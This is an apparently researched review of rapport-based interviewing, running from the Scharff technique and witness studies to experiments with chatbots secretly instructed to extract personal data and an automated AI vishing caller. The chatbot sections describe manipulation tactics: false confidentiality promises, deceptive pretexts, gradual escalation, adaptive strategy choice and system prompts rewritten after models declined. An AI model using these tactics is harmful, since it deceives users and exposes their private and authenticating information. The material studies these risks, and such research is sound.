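Intelligence interviewers usually want information rather than a confession. Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, became known for getting information from prisoners of war through friendly conversation, without their realising what they had revealed.

Psychologists have reduced his method to a few elements. The interviewer is friendly, doesn't press for answers, seems to know most of the story already, and offers claims for the source to confirm or correct instead of asking direct questions. May and Granhag (2016) treat the appearance of knowing everything as the core of the technique. The technique probably works because a question reveals what the interviewer doesn't know, whereas a source who thinks the interviewer already has a fact sees little harm in discussing it. In terms of Neequaye and colleagues' account of disclosure, the technique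 reduces the harm a source expects from revealing each piece of information.

To test whether rapport draws out information, researchers need participants who have a reason to hold something back. The first experiment, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, gave 93 people information about a planned terrorist attack and told them to strike a balance in how much they revealed. Other role-plays use a story to give participants reasons both to talk and to stay silent. In one, Neequaye and colleagues asked participants to imagine working in a café that overlooked a gang's meeting place. Talking could help a friend's nephew, whom the gang was threatening, but the gang might take revenge.

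*A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* (Luke, 2020) pooled the experiments on Scharff's method. The technique drew out more new information, made the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and led people to underestimate how much they had revealed. That underestimation may be the most worrying finding for anyone trying to protect secrets, because people who don't realise they have given something away won't report it. It also means that studies can't measure how much participants disclosed by asking them afterwards.

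Luke cautions that the experiments leave out parts of what Scharff did in the field, and that researchers need outcome measures closer to what matters in practice. A new detail counts towards the score in an experiment, but an intelligence service may have no use for it.

### Rapport in a text chat

Chatbots mostly work in text, so the closest human comparison is an interviewer who types. *Eliciting information in online interactions* (Hope, De La Fuente Vilar and colleagues, 2022) presents a pre-registered experiment on such interviews, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data. It reports 202 participants, but the later account from CREST, which describes the procedure in detail, reports 198.

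Participants played a source whose friend John had become involved with right-wing extremists. They received an information pack of text, pictures, video clips and animations about his online activism, a meeting where he discussed putting up ideological stickers and harming anyone who got in the way, and signs that worse was coming. The researchers wanted participants to feel torn between helping the authorities and protecting a friend. They piloted the materials on 98 people to check that participants understood the dilemma and did not simply reveal everything.

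Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three interviews, all conducted by written chat. The control interviewer was businesslike and asked direct, focused questions. In the other two interviews, the interviewer opened warmly and stressed that the participant could choose whether to answer. The interviewer also echoed the participant's words, encouraged them to go on and acknowledged that the subject was difficult.

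All participants first gave an account in response to open prompts about John, his motives and his activities. In one of the two rapport versions, the interviewer then told participants that they were the ones with the information, and later asked focused questions about who, what, where and when. In the other, the interviewer gave the impression of already knowing a lot, as in the Scharff technique, and later presented claims for participants to confirm or deny. The researchers matched the number of claims to the number of focused questions. Every interview ended with one more open request for information.

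Interviews that combined rapport with focused questions produced significantly more correct pieces of information than the control interview. Participants rated the interviewer more favourably in the rapport versions. A later CREST report, *Probing for information in online interactions*, adds that participants did not necessarily notice they had revealed more. So rapport can help an interviewer get information in a typed conversation, at least when the source knows the other person is an investigator.

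Participants who received the claims disclosed less than those who were asked the focused questions on the same topics. People feel some pressure to respond to a statement, or correct a wrong one, when they are face to face, but in a chat they could ignore it or reply vaguely. CREST links this to Luke's meta-analysis, in which the technique did less to make an interviewer seem knowledgeable when the interview was remote. Some tactics that work face to face may therefore not be a threat when a chatbot uses them.

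The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of rapport. In the initial account, interviewers in the rapport versions asked two follow-up questions that the control interviewers did not, and some of the extra information may have come from those questions. CREST also doesn't say how much more participants disclosed, so the result is better evidence that disclosure increased than of how much it increased.

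The participants often sounded cooperative while controlling what they gave away. They seemed to estimate what the interviewer already knew and how much they could plausibly claim not to know. Some offered facts they thought the interviewer had, or answered a follow-up by repeating the same fact in new words. They explained, without being asked, why they couldn't know certain things. Others denied facts they knew, claimed a poor memory, changed the subject or made jokes. When they did talk about John, they tended to stress his good qualities and blame the group. Much of this would have counted as disclosure if the researchers had measured it in words, so it matters that they counted correct pieces of information.

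Rapport may weaken these defences. Hillner, writing for CREST, reports that it seems to reduce passivity and "no comment" replies. In one experiment Hillner describes, participants who talked with interviewers about what they had in common felt more connected, cooperated more and shared more relevant information. Palo Alto University's *The virtue of similarity* summarises a 2019 study by Brimbal and colleagues on people who hold back out of loyalty to someone else. Stressing what the source shared with the interviewer helped to overcome that reluctance, and was more promising than stressing how the source differed from the person under investigation.

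Elicitors can also spoil a conversation by asking for too much. For *Probing for information in online interactions*, researchers showed British and Chinese participants invented chats in which a stranger tried to learn someone's personal details. Participants noticed when the stranger pushed for a location or asked about earnings, and they rated the rapport lower afterwards. They thought an apology would help most to keep the conversation going and that carrying on as if nothing had happened would help least. Chinese participants had more confidence in the apology than British participants did. But participants were reading someone else's conversation and had been told to judge how it was going, so a person enjoying their own chat may be slower to notice such questions.

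*How multiple interviews and interview framing influence the development and maintenance of rapport* reports two simulated suspect-interview experiments. Rapport carried over to a second meeting with the same interviewer, and interviewers could still build it after a poor start. These results are more encouraging for interviewers than the tapes of terrorism suspects, in which they had to start building rapport again each day, but the experiments used volunteers, who have far less reason than real suspects to change their minds overnight.

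### What witnesses remember

Rapport serves a different purpose with witnesses who want to help. It might free their attention for remembering or make them willing to try harder, but it might also make them so eager to please that they guess.

Nahouli, Dando and colleagues (2021), in *Rapport building and witness memory*, tested the effects of what an interviewer says separately from those of how he behaves. Eighty adults watched a film of a bar fight, less than two minutes long, and the same man interviewed them all a day later. With one group he added friendly talk, including five minutes at the start when he asked about their lives and told them about his own. With a second group he smiled, nodded, made eye contact and sat in a relaxed way. With a third group he did both, and with a fourth he did neither.

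Witnesses gave more correct information without making more errors when the interviewer behaved warmly, both when they told the story freely and when he probed for details. Friendly talk made their free accounts less accurate. Witnesses also rated the interview far more positively when he behaved warmly, with or without friendly talk, than when he used only friendly talk or neither.

The experiment can't show that a chatbot, which has only words, will harm witnesses' memory. When the interviewer used friendly talk alone, he left out the smiles, nods and relaxed posture that normally go with it, which may have seemed odd or insincere. A person typing to a chatbot doesn't see a face that contradicts the words. The same man also did all the interviews, so the result may partly reflect how well he performed each style.

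Earlier experiments with adult witnesses also had mixed results. Nahouli and colleagues describe several in which rapport improved recall, one in which rapport built through talk increased incorrect details, and another in which rapport built through both talk and behaviour made no difference. Some evidence also suggests that rapport protects witnesses from misleading information they hear after the event. The results differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Collins and colleagues compared a warm interviewer with a neutral one and with one who was abrupt and forceful, while Holmberg and Madsen used an indifferent, unfriendly interviewer as the comparison. Better results with a warm interviewer than with a rude one may only show that rudeness is harmful.

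In another CREST study, 131 participants experienced a mock crime in virtual reality and then described it to an interviewer, either face to face or through Skype's text chat. Those interviewed in person gave higher ratings for attentiveness, trust and respect, and expertise, but they felt no more connected in the conversation. They reported no more details of the crime, though they gave more peripheral details and more incorrect ones, perhaps because it is harder to answer "nothing else" to a person sitting opposite. Overall accuracy was no lower in the chat interviews, despite somewhat weaker rapport. Testimony therefore still needs checking when a witness likes the interviewer, including when the interviewer is an AI.

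### Trials of interviewer training

If only a few gifted people could use rapport well, their scarcity would limit how often it was used. Trainers have found rapport hard to teach. Akca and colleagues reviewed 30 courses and found that questioning technique and rapport-building were among the skills that most often failed to improve.

In *Enhancing investigative interview skills with brief educational videos*, Gabbert, Scott and Brouillard tested whether two short videos could improve interviewing. A 23-minute video covered asking questions and a 17-minute video covered rapport, and both explained why the recommended techniques work. Forty-four psychology students interviewed a mock witness over Zoom for about ten minutes, watched the videos and later interviewed another mock witness. Some did an extra interview before the videos so the researchers could check for the effects of practice.

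After the videos, the students asked more open questions, up from 1.5 to 3.0 per interview, and leading and multiple questions fell from 3.7 to 2.0. Observers who did not know which interviews came first raised their ratings of the interviewer's rapport from 4.0 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The extra practice interview brought no significant improvement. Gabbert and colleagues did not measure whether the witnesses revealed more, and the witnesses were actors with instructions on how to answer. The students were volunteers, nearly all of them women, and none was a police officer. The trial shows that beginners can pick up the behaviour quickly, but it does not show how long they keep it.

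*Evaluating the benefits of a rapport-based approach to investigative interviews* (Brimbal, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) reports on a training course for 67 American law enforcement investigators. The investigators interviewed 125 semi-cooperative people, some before the course and some after it. After the course, they used more of the techniques, which included better questions as well as rapport-building. Greater use of the techniques was associated with interviewees feeling more rapport and trust, which in turn was associated with more cooperation and disclosure.

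This is better evidence for the proposed path than the police recordings, because the course deliberately changed how interviewers behaved. But the trial had no untrained comparison group and only compared investigators before and after the course, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The link to disclosure was also indirect and statistical, so interviewers' general skill may again explain part of it.

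Evaluations with real suspects are limited by uncertainty about guilt. Russano and colleagues studied 43 investigators' interrogations before and after a five-day course designed by practitioners. The techniques it taught were associated with more cooperation, disclosure and confessions, but no one could be certain which confessions were true. *How to Build Rapport* describes a course for counter-terrorism officers, who afterwards used more helpful behaviours and fewer harmful ones, and obtained more information from suspects. However, several other factors could explain the extra information.

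## Experiments in which chatbots seek personal information

People who open a chatbot usually think they are the ones asking for something, whereas most participants in the experiments with human interviewers knew that someone was questioning them. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal information chatbots could collect when given hidden instructions to seek it, whether the information was true, and whether users grew suspicious. The chatbots that collected the most information also drew the most lies and suspicion.

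### Four kinds of chatbot

The researchers made 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three openly available models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The instructions produced four types of chatbot:

- Benign: it chatted normally, with no instruction to collect anything.
- Direct: it openly asked for personal information in every exchange, with no tactic to encourage an answer.
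- User-benefit: it dealt with the user's request first, then asked for personal information.
- Reciprocal: it did the same, but also offered empathy and emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judging and promised confidentiality.

The reciprocal chatbot comes closest to professional rapport-building, but it also promised confidentiality, which a real data thief would violate. That promise may have made the conversation feel safe as much as the chatbot's empathy did, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

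Zhan and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 98 of the 600 who finished, for failing attention checks, barely using the chatbot or giving the same answer to every question. That left 502 people, with 40 to 45 randomly assigned to each chatbot. Each participant received $4 for about 20 minutes. Participants could discuss anything, and the researchers told them only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated the conversation, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data.

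To count disclosures, the researchers used NuExtract, a language model trained to pull specific facts out of text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, and the score was the total number of items it found. Every item counted equally, whether it was a hobby or a health condition and whether or not it was true.

One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand to check the software. The two sets of codes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.818. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

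κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0.818 means that agreement was about 82% of the way from chance to perfect. That is good enough for comparing groups, but less so for counting exactly what any one person revealed.

### More items or truer ones

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most items, with no statistically significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly fewer than either, and the benign chatbot collected the fewest, with most people disclosing almost nothing. The researchers had predicted that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most. It may have failed to collect more than the direct chatbot because the two often behaved alike. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also met the user's request before asking for data, without being instructed to.

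The reciprocal chatbot's advantages were in how people saw it and in how honestly they answered. This table compares the four types, with "high" and "low" meaning relative to one another:

| Chatbot | Items collected | Perceived privacy risk | Trust compared with benign | Verified fakers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Low | – | 3 (7.5%) |
| Direct | Most | High | Lower | 16 (40%) |
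| User-benefit | Most | High | Lower | 17 (42.5%) |
| Reciprocal | In between | Low | No significant difference | 4 (10%) |

The last column comes from a check against recruitment records. Prolific already held each participant's age, gender, country, employment status, student status and ethnicity. In the survey after the chat, participants said whether they had given the chatbot false information. Zhan and colleagues compared the records with the conversations of a random sample of 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they hadn't. Many conversations contained nothing to compare. Of the 41 people they could check who said they had given false information, 40 had given false details. Of the 20 they could check who said they had been truthful, 17 had given details that matched.

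People were therefore accurate about their own honesty in 57 of 61 cases (93%), which makes the survey answers from the full sample more believable. Those answers show the same pattern, with participants reporting that they gave more false and incomplete information to the direct and user-benefit chatbots than to the other two.

The percentages in the table are shares of the 40 fakers, not of each chatbot's users. The groups were about the same size, so the 16 fakers who had the direct chatbot can still reasonably be compared with the four who had the reciprocal one. The benign figure is less informative, since people who are never asked their age have little opportunity to lie about it. The check covered only basic demographic facts, so nobody knows how truthful people were about their health or income.

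It is still unclear which chatbot collected the most true information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct chatbot collects ten items, of which 40% are false, and a reciprocal one collects seven, of which 10% are false. The direct chatbot then gets 6 true items and the reciprocal one 6.3. A slightly larger gap in quantity would reverse the result. A fraudster might prefer the shorter list either way, because they couldn't tell which four of the ten items were false. A user who suspects nothing is also less likely to leave or warn others.

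Many people who thought a chatbot was asking for too much kept talking but gave it false or partial answers. Participants in CREST's text-chat experiment responded to a human interviewer in much the same way, sounding cooperative while controlling what they revealed. Some people lied to the chatbots about facts that Prolific already had and could share with the researchers, which suggests they were reacting to the chatbot itself and not just to being in a study.

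Participants described the reciprocal chatbot as supportive and natural. One said its manner made them comfortable enough to share more about their concerns. A minority found its stories about other people artificial, but none complained about the supportive tone. Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots often found the questions abrupt, irrelevant or too sensitive.

The friendlier, reciprocal chatbot collected fewer items even though all three malicious types asked for personal data about equally often, and the reason is unclear. When Zhan and colleagues presented the trial, they quoted one participant who liked that the reciprocal chatbot stayed with them and did not jump ahead to other subjects. The score counted separate facts, and a conversation that stays on one worry may produce fewer of them but a fuller story.

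### How the result became "empathy extracts the most"

In the Euronews article *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, Desmarais (2025) wrongly reported that chatbots using empathy or emotional support extracted the most information. The mistake is understandable because the paper's abstract calls the social strategies "the most effective", and its introduction and discussion use similar wording. The researchers seem to mean the best combination of quantity, honesty and low suspicion. When discussing the trial's limits, they write more clearly that the reciprocal chatbots drew less information but more of it was true.

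King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) put the increase at "up to 12.5 times", a figure the press also reported, without explaining the calculation. The number appears in neither the paper nor the conference slides. It may be the ratio between the most productive chatbot and a benign one, but such a ratio is unstable when the benign group disclosed almost nothing. For example, a chatbot that collected 12.5 items would have collected 12.5 times as many as a benign one if the typical benign conversation contained one item, but only about six times as many if it contained two. The trial supports the claim that malicious instructions greatly increased disclosure, but not a particular multiple.

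### Chatbots against a web form

For comparison, Zhan and colleagues also tested a form, which websites have long used to collect personal data. They showed it to 50 more people before a promised chat. The form was optional and offered a better, more personalised experience in return for details such as age, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) disclosed anything. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information, as did one of the other nine.

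The researchers compared the form with the two most productive combinations in the main trial, both using Llama 3 70B. The user-benefit version obtained personal information from 39 of 40 people (97.5%) and the reciprocal version from 40 of 43 (93%). Across all the malicious chatbots, more than 90% of people disclosed personal information.

Some of this gap reflects the choices each method offered. People could skip the form with one click, without giving any data. In a chat, a user has to ignore or refuse each question, and almost any conversation about one's own life reveals something. The form group also joined later, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the form and the chatbots. The benign chatbot is the better control for measuring the effect of the hidden instructions.

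The researchers also noted that only 6% of the form group completed every field, whereas chatbot users answered 84% to 88% of the personal questions they received. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of questions, so they are not directly comparable. Someone who completed most of the form, but not all of it, would not be counted in the 6%.

The difference in depth is harder to explain away. The form's open question received three short replies, including one from a person who said they liked country music. A person who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to describe meeting their partner at 16, their wedding plans and their mother's opposition to the marriage. A form would probably not have asked about the mother's views, and she had no say in whether they were shared with a chatbot.

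### How far the trial reaches

People mostly disclosed facts they might tell a stranger. They most often shared their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Some people revealed health conditions or income, but less often. These facts can still help a fraudster when combined, but people's willingness to share them is only weak evidence that a chatbot could obtain a bank password.

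The participants were also unusually experienced at answering researchers' questions for money, as each had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more. They may have trusted the chatbot because a university was running it. But they had no real need for its help, and a person seeking advice about a divorce or an illness might disclose much more. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

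Each person had only one conversation, which can't show whether rapport builds over several days or whether users start to notice how often the chatbot asks about them. A later experiment on romance fraud let trust develop for a week.

The models in the trial are now far behind the best available. Zhan and colleagues used open models so that sensitive conversations would stay on university servers. They also compared the models' replies to invented users with those of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, and found that the same instructions produced similar replies. The largest model collected significantly more information than the two smaller ones, while people's views of risk and trust hardly changed. It also held more natural conversations and gave better advice. When one participant, presumably joking, mentioned a hobby of dancing with squirrels, it replied with facts about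 squirrels and then asked about the participant's family.

This suggests that a more capable model with the same instructions would collect more personal data. But a comparison of three old models is a weak basis for predicting how much more, and a newer model might refuse the instructions. All the models in the trial declined to seek personal data until the researchers changed the system prompt.

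### Going after a particular fact

A fraudster may want only one type of information, such as a phone number or financial details. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that sought one chosen type of information while helping with an ordinary task. The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recruited 84 people, most of them students, through posters in WeChat groups and ran the study in Chinese in November 2024. Each person had nine conversations about their studies, work or daily life.

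The chatbots used four broad approaches: moving gradually from neutral subjects to private ones, relying on people's urge to correct mistakes, appealing to social norms, and misleading people about why the information was needed. Some kept to one approach, others picked one at random for each reply, and an adaptive version chose based on how the user was responding. The baseline chatbot also had a hidden aim and instructions to stay inconspicuous, but used none of the four approaches. The chatbots had a specific target in half of the design and were told to collect whatever they could in the other half.

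When seeking a specific type of personal information, chatbots using the four approaches obtained at least one item of that type in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. The adaptive version had the highest rate, at 73.3%.

Other figures in *Power of Words* suggest a smaller increase. When the researchers compare individual approaches, they give the baseline as 32.7%, without explaining the difference. The six strategy versions average about 57%, roughly 75% higher than that baseline. The chatbots using the strategies did better on either set of figures, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. The study also divided 84 people among 14 combinations of strategy and aim, leaving only about six people in each. Each person had nine conversations, but the extra data can't make up for having so few people, especially as some disclosed far more than others.

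Having a target mattered most for the information that people rarely volunteer. These are the shares of conversations in which the chatbots obtained each type:

| Type of information | When it was the target | With no specific target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking, such as location | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
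| Authenticating, used to prove identity | 44% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying, because Zhan and colleagues' chatbots had little success with such information. In one conversation, a student who wanted help with time management gave a phone number to get reminders that the chatbot had no means of sending. In another, the chatbot gave a plausible excuse for requesting a work password, but the employee refused because company policy forbade sharing it, and the chatbot dropped the request and returned to the task.

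The Tsinghua researchers did not check whether any of the information was true. Participants said afterwards that it was genuine, but Zhan and colleagues' results give a reason to check. If pressure for a specific fact leads people to invent one, some of the information the chatbots obtained was useless to an attacker.

The researchers also conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation. Their main evidence is that participants rated the adaptive chatbot about as highly as the baseline for trust and satisfaction when it had a target, and higher when it had none. The groups were too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that the ratings were equal. Participants could also have trusted the chatbot and still noticed its tactics. Their comments are more helpful. Many thought the chatbot needed their information to do the task well, and one found it hard to refuse because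 it seemed so enthusiastic. In the terms used for human disclosure, the chatbot raised the expected benefit of answering and made refusal feel impolite.

Changing the model made no significant difference, which the researchers take as a sign that small, cheap models would work as well. However, GPT-4o wrote every reply users saw. The other two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, only helped decide what it should do. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model could hold the conversation by itself.

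### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Zhan and colleagues' trial, or a comparable trial using models released in 2026. More recent research bears on parts of the explanation. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), participants described their use of ordinary chatbots. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, sometimes about grief or trauma, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few became suspicious when a chatbot failed at a task and responded with sympathy, and one felt manipulated when it acknowledged their frustration without fixing the problem.

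These accounts fit the trial's finding that empathy makes disclosure feel safer, and they suggest that empathy works best alongside real help. They are weaker evidence that empathy increases disclosure, because people who were already upset may have shared more and received more sympathetic replies. In the trial, adding empathy and the other reciprocal behaviours to a helpful chatbot reduced the number of items it collected.

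*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people revealed more after a computer gave information about itself, an effect Moon found as early as 2000. But the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate, which may be why some participants disliked the reciprocal chatbot's stories. A newer model that fitted its stories more closely to the user's situation might avoid that reaction, though no trial has yet tested whether it would collect more personal information.

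### Secrets people have reason to keep

None of these studies gave people a strong reason to stay silent. The closest test was a study of vishing, or fraud by phone. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an automated caller from GPT-4 and speech software. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a mixture of public and sensitive information. Each person took three calls without knowing that the callers were automated. Two calls were harmless, but in the third, the caller pretended to be someone with a legitimate need for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's social security number.

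The researchers ran the study with four successive groups of 60, warning each more strongly than the last:

| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed the sensitive item |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has suffered such attacks and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

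In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed the item they were asked for. The caller obtained the phone number from 61% of the people it asked, the social security number from 50% and the login details from 44%. People were only slightly more careful with more dangerous information. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the participants.

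Even with the strongest warning, a third of participants disclosed something they had been told to protect. But the secrets belonged to an imaginary company, and participants faced no consequences for revealing them. They were also playing a secretary whose job was to help callers, which may have made refusing feel like doing the job badly. The employee who protected a real work password in Zhang and colleagues' study had more to lose.

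The phone study also provides little evidence about rapport, because the caller relied on a false identity and a plausible reason for asking. Longer calls were less successful, which Figueiredo and colleagues suggest is because people had more time to notice the deception. A simpler possible explanation is that the system ended a call once it had the information it was seeking, so successful calls tended to be short. The study can't show whether a caller who spent twenty minutes building trust would do better or worse.

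Researchers can't ethically try to extract people's real passwords or their employers' secrets, which makes a realistic test difficult. They could adapt the experiments on human sources, such as the one by Neequaye and colleagues in which informants could lose points towards a prize by talking. A chatbot trial could pay participants to keep an invented secret and randomly assign them to a friendly or a businesslike chatbot.

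## Comparisons of AI and human interviewers

The chatbots in those trials did not disclose their instructions to collect personal data. AI systems also interview people openly, for social scientists, polling companies and employers. These interviews are better for testing whether people tell a machine more than they would tell a person. The evidence is mixed, partly because "more" can mean a more embarrassing admission, a wider range of subjects or more text.

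### Believing that nobody is listening

In 2014 the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported that people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer, an animated character on a screen, when they thought it was automated. According to the university, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes how the team varied who participants believed was controlling the character separately from who actually was. They recruited 239 people for a health interview with the character, which nodded, expressed sympathy and asked follow-up questions. The experimenter told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and told the others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its words.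 In both groups, software controlled the character in some interviews and a hidden operator controlled it in the rest.

People who believed the character was automated reported less fear of being judged (16.5, against 18.6 for those who believed a person operated it) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who actually controlled the character made no detectable difference to either score. The paper gives the gap in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39, a modest effect. The researchers excluded everyone who hadn't believed what they were told, apparently about 64 people, so the two remaining groups may have differed in more than belief. The companion paper measured only how people felt about the interview, not what they revealed.

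The experiment compared the effects of two beliefs about the same virtual interviewer and did not include a face-to-face human interviewer. In *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers*, Faust and Artstein studied screening interviews at the same institute and found that people talked substantially less to an animated character than to a human interviewer, with twice as many "ums" and similar pauses. Both results can be true, because a virtual interviewer may be less intimidating when people think it is automated and still get less out of them than a person would.

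In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, a later study from the institute, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tried to show that rapport encourages people to disclose more than anonymity alone does. They asked 24 members of the US National Guard, just back from Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The Guard members reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, which goes on their military record, 0.33 on an anonymous copy and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. In a second sample of 126 serving and former military personnel, the gap between the interviewer and the anonymous form was smaller (1.21 against 1.05) and fell just short of statistical significance. The difference came from people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form.

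Lucas and colleagues attribute the greater disclosure in the interview to rapport, since the form was equally anonymous. But the interviewer invited people to describe their experiences, while the form used yes-or-no questions. The anonymous form also always came first, which gave people time to think before the interview. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also never tested a virtual interviewer without the sympathy and nodding, so their explanation remains a guess.

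*Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a paper on users of the mental-health chatbot Clare, describes a more recent study in which people rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether they talked to a chatbot or a human. They feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more.

### Against a trained interviewer

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and human interviewers who had nothing to conceal from the students they interviewed. The study randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI system or one of two people with some training in interviewing. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person. Both used the same chat window and interview guide, which covered times when the student had needed help with their studies and had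 or hadn't asked for it.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Students interviewed | 20 | 21 |
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to produce a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Average characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
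| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviews produced 65% more text because the AI asked about 2.2 times as many questions, though the answers it got were about three quarters as long (2.2 × 0.75 = 1.65; see table). The difference in answer length was not statistically significant and may just be a result of the faster questioning. The AI could ask more questions because it composed each one in three seconds, while a human interviewer needed 39 seconds to read the answer and type the next question. Much of that advantage should disappear in speech, where people don't have to type.

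Two coders rated the answers in unlabeled transcripts as about equally specific. The sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, or an AI advantage of up to about 0.4. Guven and colleagues also didn't count separate facts. Twice as many answers of similar quality might contain much more information, or might contain the same information split into smaller pieces.

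All 22 skipped questions came from AI interviews. The students may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its follow-up questions, which often continued up to the researchers' limit. The comparison was also a little unfair to both sides, because the AI ran on a small model with about 7 billion parameters, far behind the current best, and the interview guide left out the friendly opening that human interviewers normally use to build rapport.

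An AI interviewer can keep people talking without getting much information from them. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students about their use of AI, then asked the students about the experience. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. A student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused. Others put in less effort, and one said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper".

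Only 21 of the bot's 428 turns asked participants for an example or more detail about something they had just said. In 116 turns it gave bare acknowledgements, some of which participants found hollow and repetitive. In 30 it paraphrased what they had told it, and this was what made them feel it was listening. The bot had instructions to ask one question at a time, but more than a quarter of its turns with questions contained several, and people tended to answer the first and forget the others.

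The median length of students' answers was almost the same in the bot's interview and in the human-led conversation afterwards, between 18 and 19 words. The two conversations covered different subjects, so this isn't a fair test of the bot, but it does show that a "shallower" conversation need not have shorter answers. The students were also describing the bot to one of the people who built it, which may have softened their criticism.

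### Against a questionnaire or a busy recruiter

Many organisations would use an AI interviewer in place of a questionnaire, because they could not afford thousands of human interviews. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and trade tariffs, either to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions or in an ordinary survey.

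The chatbot drew out 0.75 more reasons for people's views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. People wrote more than twice as many words and were almost as satisfied, even though the median interview took about 14 minutes instead of six. The number of reasons is a better measure than the number of words. The experiment can't show whether a human who asked the same follow-ups would have done as well. People's opinions also became slightly more polarised after they had explained them, so the interview slightly changed the opinions it was supposed to measure.

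Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI caller on 104 members of an American survey panel who had agreed to take surveys by phone. In the second round of calls, 70 people picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, which told them that the caller was an AI, and 30 finished the survey. Most of those who later gave their opinion were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer, but the researchers asked only people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions. Several of the researchers work for the company that built the AI.

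The largest comparison by far comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI introduced itself as an AI and said that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide whom to hire. Human and AI interviewers both worked from a list of up to 14 topics.

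The median AI interview covered nine topics and the median human interview five. Half the AI interviews covered ten or more, compared with a quarter of the human ones. However, recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended about 7% early for that reason. Some of the extra topics are therefore ones that a recruiter had chosen to skip. A relevant reply with as few as three meaningful words was enough for a topic to count as covered.

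The extra information seems to have been useful, though. The company made offers to 9.7% of applicants in the AI group and 8.7% in the human group, and the AI group's offers did not turn out worse. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 57% of the human group. One explanation is that recruiters had better information about applicants, and another is that they were judging someone else's interview instead of their own.

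Applicants did not find the AI noticeably more comfortable or less stressful, and 5% refused to go on talking to it. Among those given a choice, 78% chose the AI, but this overstates their preference for it, because the AI phoned anyone who hadn't chosen in time and explained how it worked before asking them to decide. Applicants who chose the AI had lower scores in language and reasoning. They may have expected a machine to be more forgiving, like the student who felt that the bot was never confused by her English. They may also have been less ready to book a time with a recruiter.

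### Fear of judgement or a felt relationship

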